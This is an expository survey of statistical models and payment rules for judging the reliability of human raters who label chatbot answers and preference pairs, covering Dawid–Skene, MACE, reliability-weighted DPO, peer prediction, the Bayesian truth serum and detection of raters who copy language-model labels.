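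The model gives every item a hidden true label and every rater a table of error rates. Here is a possible table for a cautious rater who checks chatbot answers for harm:

| True label | Rater says "fine" | Rater says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful | 5% | 95% |

If 6% of the answers are harmful, this rater is right only 53% of the time, but their labels are still useful. They are ten times as likely to label an answer "fine" when it is fine as when it is harmful, so their "fine" labels are good evidence and their "harmful" labels are weak evidence. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. If a rater's two rows are identical, their labels are unrelated to the truth, and the model gives them no weight.

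The tables would be easy to fill in if the true labels were known, and the true labels would be easy to estimate if the tables were known. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how often each rater gives each label to each kind of item, and how common each true label is.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability of every possible true label for each item.
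4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. An answer with an 80% chance of being harmful now counts as 0.8 of a harmful answer and 0.2 of a fine one. Stop when the figures no longer change.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

(share of items with true label k) × (probability that rater 1 gives their label to a k item) × (the same for rater 2) × …

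Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and picks answer B, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time pick answer A. Assume also that, before anyone rates them, both answers are equally likely to be better. If B is better, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If A is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that B is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though A won the vote. Six of the weaker raters would have to pick A before A became more likely to be the better answer.

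Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximization, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". It may seem surprising that it can discover who the better rater is. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Suppose the three raters above label many two-way items and make independent mistakes. The better rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. For any two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

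2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

With three raters, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Solving them for the most accurate rater gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p is 90%.

The accuracy could also be 10%, because the agreement rates would be identical if all three raters were wrong as often as they now seem to be right. The model therefore has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that the model cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones if too many raters deliberately answer wrongly, though they found no sign of such raters in their own data.

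The method also needs a lot of labels. If the two weaker raters happened to agree on 54% of items instead of 52%, the better rater's estimated accuracy would drop from 90% to 78%. At 51% agreement, the estimate would exceed 100%, which is impossible. On 100 items, agreement rates commonly vary by five percentage points by chance. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for these models, notes that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Such figures are rarely believable. By default, the package uses Bayesian methods, which start from a prior assumption about plausible error rates and adjust it to the data.

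Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to a task in which people chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of the words. The researchers then collected up to 25 crowdworker labels per sentence, at less than half the cost of the trained annotation, and the model assigned a sense with high probability to the word in most sentences. This makes a good case for collecting many cheap labels instead of one or two expensive ones, but the model's probabilities are correct only if its assumptions hold.

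### Guessing, difficulty and severity

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, use a simpler model that separates guessing from judging. With probability θ, a rater judges an item and gives the true label. Otherwise the rater guesses, and the guess follows personal habits that have no connection with the item, such as always choosing the first option. A guess can still be right by luck:

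probability of the correct label = θ + (1 − θ) × (how often this rater guesses that label)

Researchers tested MACE on three language tasks that had expert labels, and compared its estimates of θ with how often each crowdworker was right. The correlation was 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks. Each rater's average kappa with the other raters was a weaker guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The lowest figure came from a task in which one label dominated, so the kappa paradox made average kappa nearly useless for finding good raters. MACE's own correlation on that task was only 0.44 until the researchers added a prior assumption that most raters make either a strong effort or almost none.

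MACE improved the labels much less than it improved the ranking of raters. Majority votes were right on 90%, 93% and 99% of items in the three tasks, and MACE was right on 93%, 94% and 99%. The benefit is larger for researchers who can leave some items unlabelled. When the version of MACE with the added prior assumption skipped the 10% of items it was least certain about, its accuracy on the first two tasks rose to 96% and 97%.

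The model assumes that anyone who tries gets the right answer, which Hovy and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A rater who reads both paracetamol answers carefully but chooses the wrong one because it is friendly looks the same as a rater who guessed. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adapts the idea to preference comparisons and relaxes this assumption. A careless rater chooses either answer with equal probability, while a careful rater may still choose either one, with a probability that depends on the pair.

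Another model, known as GLAD, adds the difficulty of the item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. Without a term for easiness, a rater who happened to receive hard items would look worse than an equally able colleague who received easy ones. Including difficulty does not always improve the results. On one of Hovy and colleagues' tasks, an earlier model that included it only matched MACE's 93%.

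Numerical scores raise a different problem, because raters can rank answers in the same order and still use the scale differently. Passonneau and Carpenter mention biologists who rated sentences from research articles on a scale of 1 to 7, where some leaned towards one end and others towards the middle. A Dawid–Skene table could describe these habits, but for scores from 0 to 100 it would have 101 rows and 101 columns for every rater. Educational testers, who have long had to grade essays fairly with many examiners, use a single number for a rater's severity. In the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s,

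log (probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality of the answer − severity of the rater − difficulty of reaching score k

Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. If a rater whose severity is one unit higher gives one of these two scores, the chance that it is a 4 is 27%. Once researchers have estimated each rater's severity, they can report the score an average rater would have given.

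Correcting for a rater's harshness works only if raters score some of the same answers or are assigned answers at random. Otherwise, if one rater averages 60 and another 80, the first may be harsher or may have received worse answers. Preference comparisons avoid this problem because a harsh rater is equally harsh to both answers.

### Reliability in preference comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models treats all raters alike. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common extension that gives each rater a reliability β:

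probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

When β = 1, this is the ordinary model. A rater with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer. In Crowd-BT, an older model, the rater instead follows the ordinary model with probability η and reverses it with probability 1 − η.

The two versions differ when one answer is clearly better. When the reward gap is 1, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.9 picks it 68% of the time. When the gap is 8, they pick it 98% and 90% of the time, respectively. The β version fits raters who struggle to choose between answers of similar quality, and the η version fits raters who click the wrong button or misread the instructions.

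Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fitted the β version to about 250,000 comparisons in which 4,091 crowdworkers had said which of two faces was older. Checked against the people's real ages, the fitted model ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set of reading passages, the β version scored 69.59%, compared with 68.04% for Bradley–Terry and 70.02% for Crowd-BT.

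These gains are tiny, partly because the creators of the face data had already used gold items to remove bad raters. Those items were pairs of faces with a large age gap, so they would have caught raters who were not looking but not raters who were poor at close calls. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary model's performance fell substantially and the reliability models' performance fell much less. Estimating reliability is therefore an easy way to protect against a bad workforce, but it adds little to a good one. It can even make results slightly worse when each rater has supplied only a few labels, because the estimates are then mostly noise.

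Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per rater applies to every subject. A pharmacist might deserve a high β for questions about medicines and a low one for questions about computer code. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of question, but they need even more labels from each person.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes also scoring a rater's reliability by their consistency. The score combines how well a person's choices stay the same after a delay, a change of wording and a change in the order of the answers. It would identify people who answer at random, but it would give full marks to someone who always picks the longer answer.

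### Weighting training data by reliability

Several recent methods use these estimates to train language models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Standard DPO gives every pair equal weight.

In the method of Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, the language model being trained helps to judge the raters. Let p be the probability that the model currently assigns to the rater's choice being the better answer, and η the rater's estimated reliability. The confidence in the label is

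pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

With a reliability of 0.9 and a p of 0.5, confidence is 0.9, and the label counts almost fully. If p is 0.05, confidence drops to 0.32, and training pushes the model more towards the answer the rater rejected than the one they chose. The method then updates each rater's reliability to the average confidence in their labels.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability before training starts. It runs the Dawid–Skene procedure with three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) and drops the pairs that come out as ties. The remaining pairs get more weight when reliable raters agree on them, but an evenly split pair still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

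Both teams used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified raters. Huang and colleagues also used the part of HelpSteer2 that preserves raters' disagreements. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Study | Language model | Training data | Standard DPO | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
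| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | MultiPref | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | MultiPref | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer2 | 44.3% | 46.4% |

The gains are consistent and mostly between one and four percentage points, though some others were larger. With a different training method, for example, Huang and colleagues raised Qwen's score on MultiPref from 73.1% to 80.1%. Qwen trained with DPO on MultiPref did slightly worse on a second test, Arena-Hard, where its score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

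It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters to trust. Cao and colleagues' largest improvement with DPO, seven points for Mistral, came on a dataset that did not record who had labelled what, so the method estimated a single reliability for all the labels. The improvement also depended on the starting value of that estimate. The score was 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9 and about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, compared with 28.5% for standard DPO.

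HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters either. Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as a rater, which gave them six "raters" for a dataset that about 1,000 people had labelled. Scoring patterns differ across the six positions, but a reliability estimate for a position doesn't measure how reliable any one person is.

On MultiPref, the Dawid–Skene step classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so the improved model trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Part of the gain may come from dropping doubtful pairs. To test this, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that raters said they were least confident about, which raised Llama's score from 35.6% to 36.1%, well short of the improved model's 38.3%. This supports their method, though a stricter test would have removed the same number of pairs, choosing those with split votes.

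*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a weight for each comparison rather than the accuracy of each rater. A weight of 1 means the label matches the true preference, 0 means it is the opposite, and 0.5 means it carries no information. Because every comparison has its own weight, the method could explain away almost any set of labels, so it assumes that most comparisons are reliable.

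### When the assumptions fail

All of these models assume that each item has one true label, or at least one underlying preference. When people have different values, the models treat an unusual opinion as a mistake. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences on two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. One contained 123 people's judgments of the safety of conversations, and the other was a survey of crowdworkers' opinions about their work. The researchers ranked raters by MACE, by average kappa and by a third measure, CrowdTruth, and removed those with the lowest scores.

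On the safety data, filtering with MACE or kappa helped slightly when the researchers removed only the bottom 2 to 4% of raters. On the survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody did. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average ratings away from the genuine raters' averages. An opinion survey is a hard test for a model that assumes questions have correct answers, but the safety ratings resemble those ordinarily collected for language models. Later work tries to separate differences of opinion from error.

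The study also found that few spammers fit the models' assumptions. Most labeled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. Filtering by agreement may therefore keep a rater who calls every answer "fine" and remove a careful one who disagrees with the others. Hovy and colleagues note that a researcher can keep raising agreement by deleting the rater who disagrees most, until only one rater is left.

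The other main assumption is that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model and says that the model simplifies reality. The assumption fails on hard items, which mislead many people in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of several annotators missing the same hard-to-spot names in a text.

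Shared errors make the model too confident. If five raters who are each right 70% of the time all choose the same answer, and their errors are independent, that answer has a 98.6% probability of being correct. If all five follow the same cue, such as length, they amount to one rater and the probability is 70%.

Biases that raters share can reverse the estimates of who is reliable. Suppose the better answer is more polished in 70 of 100 pairs, and the worse answer is more polished in the other 30. Three raters always choose the more polished answer, and a pharmacist always chooses the better one. The majority always chooses the more polished answer, so the first round of the Dawid–Skene procedure rates the three as 100% accurate and the pharmacist as 70% accurate. Further rounds change nothing, because these figures fit the labels perfectly. In fact, the three are 70% accurate and the pharmacist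 is 100% accurate. A training method that used the estimates would give the pharmacist's labels the least weight.

Cao and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since a language model that already favours polished answers would lower the pharmacist's estimated reliability. They acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned. In their test, the estimated reliabilities followed the true ones closely. However, the researchers created the unreliable raters by adding noise to a copy of the data, which does not reproduce a mistake that raters share.

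Gold items can expose the problem if they test for the specific mistake. On ten gold pairs in which the polished answer contains a wrong dose, the three raters would get none right and the pharmacist would get all ten right. MACE can use these known labels when it estimates the unknown ones. But the researcher has to suspect the mistake beforehand and know the right dose.

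## Scoring raters when there is no answer key

Gold items require a known answer, and the Dawid–Skene model estimates a rater's accuracy only after the rater has finished. A payment rule can influence raters before they finish, by making careful work pay better than guessing. When nobody knows the right answers, the payment has to depend on other raters' labels. In this approach, which economists call peer prediction, a rater's score depends on how much information their labels give about another rater's labels for the same items.

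### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays a rater whenever their label matches a colleague's. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and earned points if they described it with the same word. Lehmann (2024) explains the drawback in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules. Players score by guessing what their partner will type, so they gain nothing from special knowledge. For example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

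The problem is worse with rating work, because a rater can earn more by not reading at all. The two raters who each called 94 of 100 chatbot answers fine agreed on 92 of them. If one of them had called everything fine without reading, they would have agreed on 94, and if both had done so, they would have agreed on all 100.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule that uses several items at once. In its simplest form it has two steps:

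1. Take an item that both raters labelled. Add one point if their labels match.
2. Take one other item from each rater, a different one for each. Subtract one point if those two labels match.

Suppose a careful colleague labels 94% of items "fine". A rater who always says "fine" matches the colleague on 94% of shared items. The rater's label on one item also matches the colleague's label on a different item 94% of the time, since the colleague says "fine" that often regardless of what the rater sees. The bonus for the first kind of match and the penalty for the second cancel, so the rater earns zero on average. The table gives the results for other kinds of behaviour.

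| First rater | Second rater | Matches on shared items | Matches on different items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads carefully | reads carefully | 92% | 88.7% | 0.033 |
| always says "fine" | reads carefully | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| says "fine" at random, 94% of the time | reads carefully | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0 |
| always says "fine" | always says "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| reads carefully, reverses every label | reads carefully | 8% | 11.3% | −0.033 |
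| reads carefully, reverses every label | does the same | 92% | 88.7% | 0.033 |

The average payment is observed agreement minus chance agreement, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. It also shrinks when one label is rare. For raters of a given accuracy, the payment is proportional to the share of fine answers times the share of harmful ones, so when 6% of answers are harmful, it is less than a quarter of what it would be if half were. A company would then have to multiply the payments by a larger factor to make reading the answers worthwhile for raters.

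Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that under this rule, honest effort on every item is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to change. The proof assumes that each item has one of two true labels and that anyone who tries is right more than half the time. Raters must not know whose labels the rule will compare with theirs, and must not be able to pick out items on which their colleagues are likely to be weaker. If raters also cannot tell items apart before reading them, no other equilibrium pays more. There is one that pays the same, in which everybody reads carefully and reports the opposite label, but Dasgupta and Ghosh reasonably consider it unlikely.

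Everyone guessing is also an equilibrium, because reading the answers earns a rater nothing extra when everyone else's labels are noise. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that a rater's colleague on an item is a trusted person who reports honestly. In practice, though, a small chance gives raters little incentive to read. If trusted people make up 1% of the colleagues and everyone else is guessing, the first rater to start reading earns only 1% of the normal reward. The payments would have to be a hundred times larger to cover the same effort.

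*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the rule to more than two labels. Its version, correlated agreement, counts two labels as matching if they occur on the same item more often than expected by chance. A score of 4 and a score of 5 can therefore count as a match.

### A rule for preference comparisons

These rules treat items as interchangeable. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that preference comparisons are not interchangeable, because someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. They base a payment rule on this pattern, using a third answer to the same prompt.

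Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater picks A, they earn a bonus when the second picks C over B and pay an equal penalty when the third picks C over A. If they pick B, they earn the bonus when B beats C and pay the penalty when A beats C. A rater who prefers A has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so their expected payment is higher if they pick A.

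The proof requires that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. Raters must also have no reason to expect any particular answer to be better before they read it. Under these conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters behave alike, again except for the one in which everyone reverses their choice. Honest reports also earned more than false ones on real sushi preferences, although these did not fit the assumptions perfectly.

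The rule needs at least three answers to every prompt, so it cannot be applied to the many preference datasets that have only two. Filling in the missing comparisons can also make a dataset up to six times larger.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a professor of management and economics at MIT, published a different solution in 2004. It works on a single question and does not need a true answer, so it can be used for opinions. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. The answer's score is

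log (actual share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted has a positive score.

The rule assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose raters who find a chatbot answer harmful expect 40% of raters to call it harmful, while those who find it fine expect 20% to do so. If the true share were 40%, "harmful" would score 0.42 and "fine" −0.17, using natural logarithms. If it were 20%, "harmful" would score −0.14 and "fine" 0.06. Each group therefore expects its honest answer to score better, even the group that expects to be in the minority.

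Only one group can be right about the share of raters who call the answer harmful. If it is 30%, raters who answered "harmful" score 0.20 and those who answered "fine" score −0.05, although everyone was honest. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) compares this to an exam, in which a wrong answer doesn't mean that the student meant to get it wrong. A company that dismissed people for low scores on a few items would lose honest raters.

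*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's theorem with four conditions: people start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, those beliefs treat everyone as interchangeable, people's opinions are independent once the true distribution is fixed, and the group is large. Under these conditions, honesty is an equilibrium, and the average score for answers is higher than in any other equilibrium. The full rule also rewards accurate predictions.

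Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. People probably don't have a belief about others separate from their own opinion, and those who share an opinion often make quite different predictions. The incentive can also fade when people already know how common each opinion is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Prelec identified both cases, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train a language model, repeats them.

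The need for a large group is the biggest obstacle for rating work. Preference datasets usually have between one and five labels per item, far too few to measure whether an answer is surprisingly common. Later versions work with two or three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that in one of them everyone can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

### What people do when paid this way

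In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said which names and terms they recognized from a list of 72, of which 24 were invented. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while in the control group the winners were drawn at random. People paid by score claimed to recognize fewer invented items and about as many real ones. They also spent longer on the questionnaire (7:23 against 6:28 minutes). The effect was greater when the researchers offered people an extra ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

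However, the participants had not worked out the formula. The researchers had told them that honesty would score best and that an MIT professor had invented the method. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues that most experiments on the truth serum test only whether people believe the announcement. The intimidation method does improve answers, and in one study of how well laypeople judge content quality, it improved accuracy more than paying people based on the known truth did. But the announcement is strictly true only if everyone else is honest and the theorem's assumptions hold, and raters who do this work every day might find that out.

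Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is better evidence for the rule itself, because participants received no explanation and only saw their scores change. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

When people do understand a rule, they may exploit it. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who paid crowdworkers under an early form of peer prediction that had no penalty for matches on different items. The workers could see the possible payments and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on a flat fee reported more truthfully. The conditions were unfavorable to peer prediction, since the game was very simple, the workers had many rounds to learn, and telling the truth took no effort.

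Such payments may help most by increasing effort. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, people guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do extra unpaid work to get a clue. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those who bet on the truth. The researchers explained the payments in full, so the experiment tested the incentive rather than trust in an announcement.

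Lehmann also mentions two small trials in real settings, one in which students graded each other's work and one in which online workers reported facts about themselves. Peer prediction improved the data slightly in both, but Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these rules yet for science, policy or business. No large rating operation is publicly known to pay its raters this way. Researchers have begun to apply the rules to language models instead, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train them.

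### When raters share a shortcut

Subtracting matches on different items removes the reward for blind agreement, but raters can still be rewarded for agreeing on an irrelevant feature. In the earlier example, three raters always choose the more polished answer, and the pharmacist always chooses the better one, which is also the more polished one in 70 of 100 pairs. If the order of the answers is random, labels on different pairs match half the time. The three raters match each other on every shared pair and earn 0.5 per pair, while the pharmacist matches them on 70% and earns 0.2. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the pharmacist would therefore earn more by always choosing the more polished answer.

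Raters can take a much easier shortcut by using a chatbot. If several raters paste their items into the same model, their labels will match on shared items more often than on different ones, and the rule will reward them. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The company that ordered the labels first has a language model label the items too. The method then compares matches on shared and different items only among items that the company's model gave the same label.

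Suppose the model calls 100 chatbot answers fine. Two careful raters each flag 8 of them as harmful, including 6 that both flag. Their labels match 96% of the time when compared on the same answer and 85.3% of the time when compared on different answers, so each rater scores the difference, 0.107. A rater who copies the model calls all 100 fine, matches a careful colleague 92% of the time in both comparisons, and scores zero. Raters earn credit only for information they share that the model's label doesn't already provide.

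Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every kind of cheating, with a small margin of error. It requires that a cheat's AI label adds almost no information about the truth or other cheats' labels once the company's model label is known. The weaker one covers what they call naive cheating, in which a rater judges some items honestly and guesses or copies a model on the rest. In that case, honest work has the highest expected score as long as two people's honest labels are more closely related than either two AI labels or an AI label and a person's label, after allowing for the company's model label.

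They checked these conditions on two datasets. In one, five crowdworkers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 preference comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. The stronger condition failed because even separate runs of the same model had more in common than the company's copy could account for. The weaker condition held when the company used the same model as the cheats, except for GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of its labels were more closely related to each other than two people's labels were (0.256 against 0.225 on the study's measure).

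To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats. Some copied a language model's answers, some guessed at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the workforce. The table shows how often a randomly chosen genuine rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat in the tests where the copiers used GPT-4. A method that could not tell them apart would score 0.5.

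| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method barely improved on correlated agreement for the comments but was much better for the preference comparisons. In the worst tenth of trials on those comparisons, the three older methods scored 0.43 or less, which means they ranked cheats above genuine raters more often than not. The new method scored above 0.77 in nine trials out of ten. It did well even though this was the case where the weaker condition did not hold, probably because at most a fifth of the raters were copying GPT-4 and each was usually compared with a genuine rater. If most raters copied GPT-4, the copiers could score higher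 than the genuine raters.

The older methods sometimes did better. When the copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference comparisons, Dawid–Skene scored 0.96 and the new method 0.91. When there are few copiers, or they all use different models, they disagree with the majority and are easy to spot without AI labels. The new method also requires the company to guess which model the copiers use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company that is unsure calculate a score with each likely model and keep the lowest. The new method usually beat correlated agreement even when the model had labelled only half the items.

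The method can fail when a rater combines their own judgment with the model's. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can sometimes score higher than honest work, but they consider such strategies complex and impractical. That seems too optimistic, because a rater can read an answer, ask a chatbot about it and flag it if either finds a problem. This is such a strategy, and the rater may not think of it as cheating.

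More fundamentally, the method assumes people know something the model doesn't. If the model is the better judge, the agreement that remains among people after accounting for its label may be mostly shared mistakes, which the method would reward. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, all far weaker than the models raters can use now. It also had no confirmed cheats to test on, and it counted every original label as honest work, although some of the original raters scored below the average simulated cheat and may have been cheating.

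## Separating rater error from real disagreement

If two raters disagree about the paracetamol pair, one of them has overlooked or misjudged the dose. But both may be right when they disagree about whether a short or a long answer about jewellery is better. An agreement coefficient cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement because the labels look the same, and the Dawid–Skene model counts both as error.

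### Noise or information

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. On this view, raters disagree because someone's attention slipped or the instructions were unclear. Researchers should therefore train raters, run pilots and improve the guidelines. They can settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote, discussion or a tie-breaker's decision, or drop the disputed items as too hard. This approach suits tasks with one correct answer, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document.

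Adjudication can also save labels. Two raters who are each right 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, disagree on 27% of pairs. If an equally good third rater decides those pairs, the final labels are 93% accurate. A majority vote of three such raters is just as accurate but takes 3 labels per pair instead of an average of 2.27. In both cases, pairs on which the first two raters made the same mistake stay wrong, and under adjudication the third rater never sees them.

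This procedure does more harm when people really disagree. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, it picks A only 65% of the time. Another team could easily get the opposite label, and a dataset with only final labels would not show how close the decision was. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

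In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an influential case that disagreement between raters can be informative and isn't always error. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said that patients with kidney failure who received a certain contrast agent showed signs of a disease. Some people labelled the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell which the sentence expressed either. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Disagreement helped to show which sentences were clear, and a single label for each sentence would have hidden this.

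Aroyo and Welty also argue that ever more detailed guidelines raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines, which took over a year to write, told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in Washington therefore counted as placing her in Washington.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels and "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank cites earlier work that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Plank accepts a single label where people largely agree, such as on whether a photograph shows a bird.

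The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans. Kraus and Kroll want to preserve disagreement on subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist language. Aroyo and Welty still exclude workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone else, after setting aside the least clear sentences. Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" goes too far, because it implies that 600 milligrams would be a safe dose if enough raters approved of it.

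### Testing whether a disagreement is real

One test is whether raters still disagree after considering each other's reasons. A rater who missed the dose will usually change their label when a colleague points it out, but a rater who likes short answers may not. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a procedure that reduces the pressure to defer to a colleague. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items and explained each label. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same four judged all the labels and explanations under blinded conditions.

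A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who chose it later rejects their own explanation for it. When colleagues who chose a different label accept the explanation, both labels are probably defensible. The method is labor-intensive, since the 1,933 explanations required 7,732 judgments, or about 15 per item. It also cannot catch a mistake that all the annotators share.

Raters can also mark the evidence for their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social media posts that some raters had called hateful and others merely offensive. Most pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones, so careless reading is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They may still have understood the difference between hateful and offensive differently, which better instructions could fix.

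Language models provide indirect evidence about why raters disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts from earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement between a model and a held-out person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided people. Disagreement therefore often comes from the text or the instructions rather than from one careless rater. But the same pattern would appear whether a question had several right answers or was just hard to answer correctly.

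Another test is whether disagreement persists when raters have clearer instructions or more information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular medical criteria. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The study compared sources of uncertainty using labels from a separate group decision by physicians. Relative to cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, but about the same when the medicine itself was uncertain (an odds ratio of 1.01).

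This result may surprise anyone who expects disagreement to follow real medical controversy. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. Adding the missing context might reduce disagreement, but nobody in the study rewrote the questions to test this. Missing context also accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

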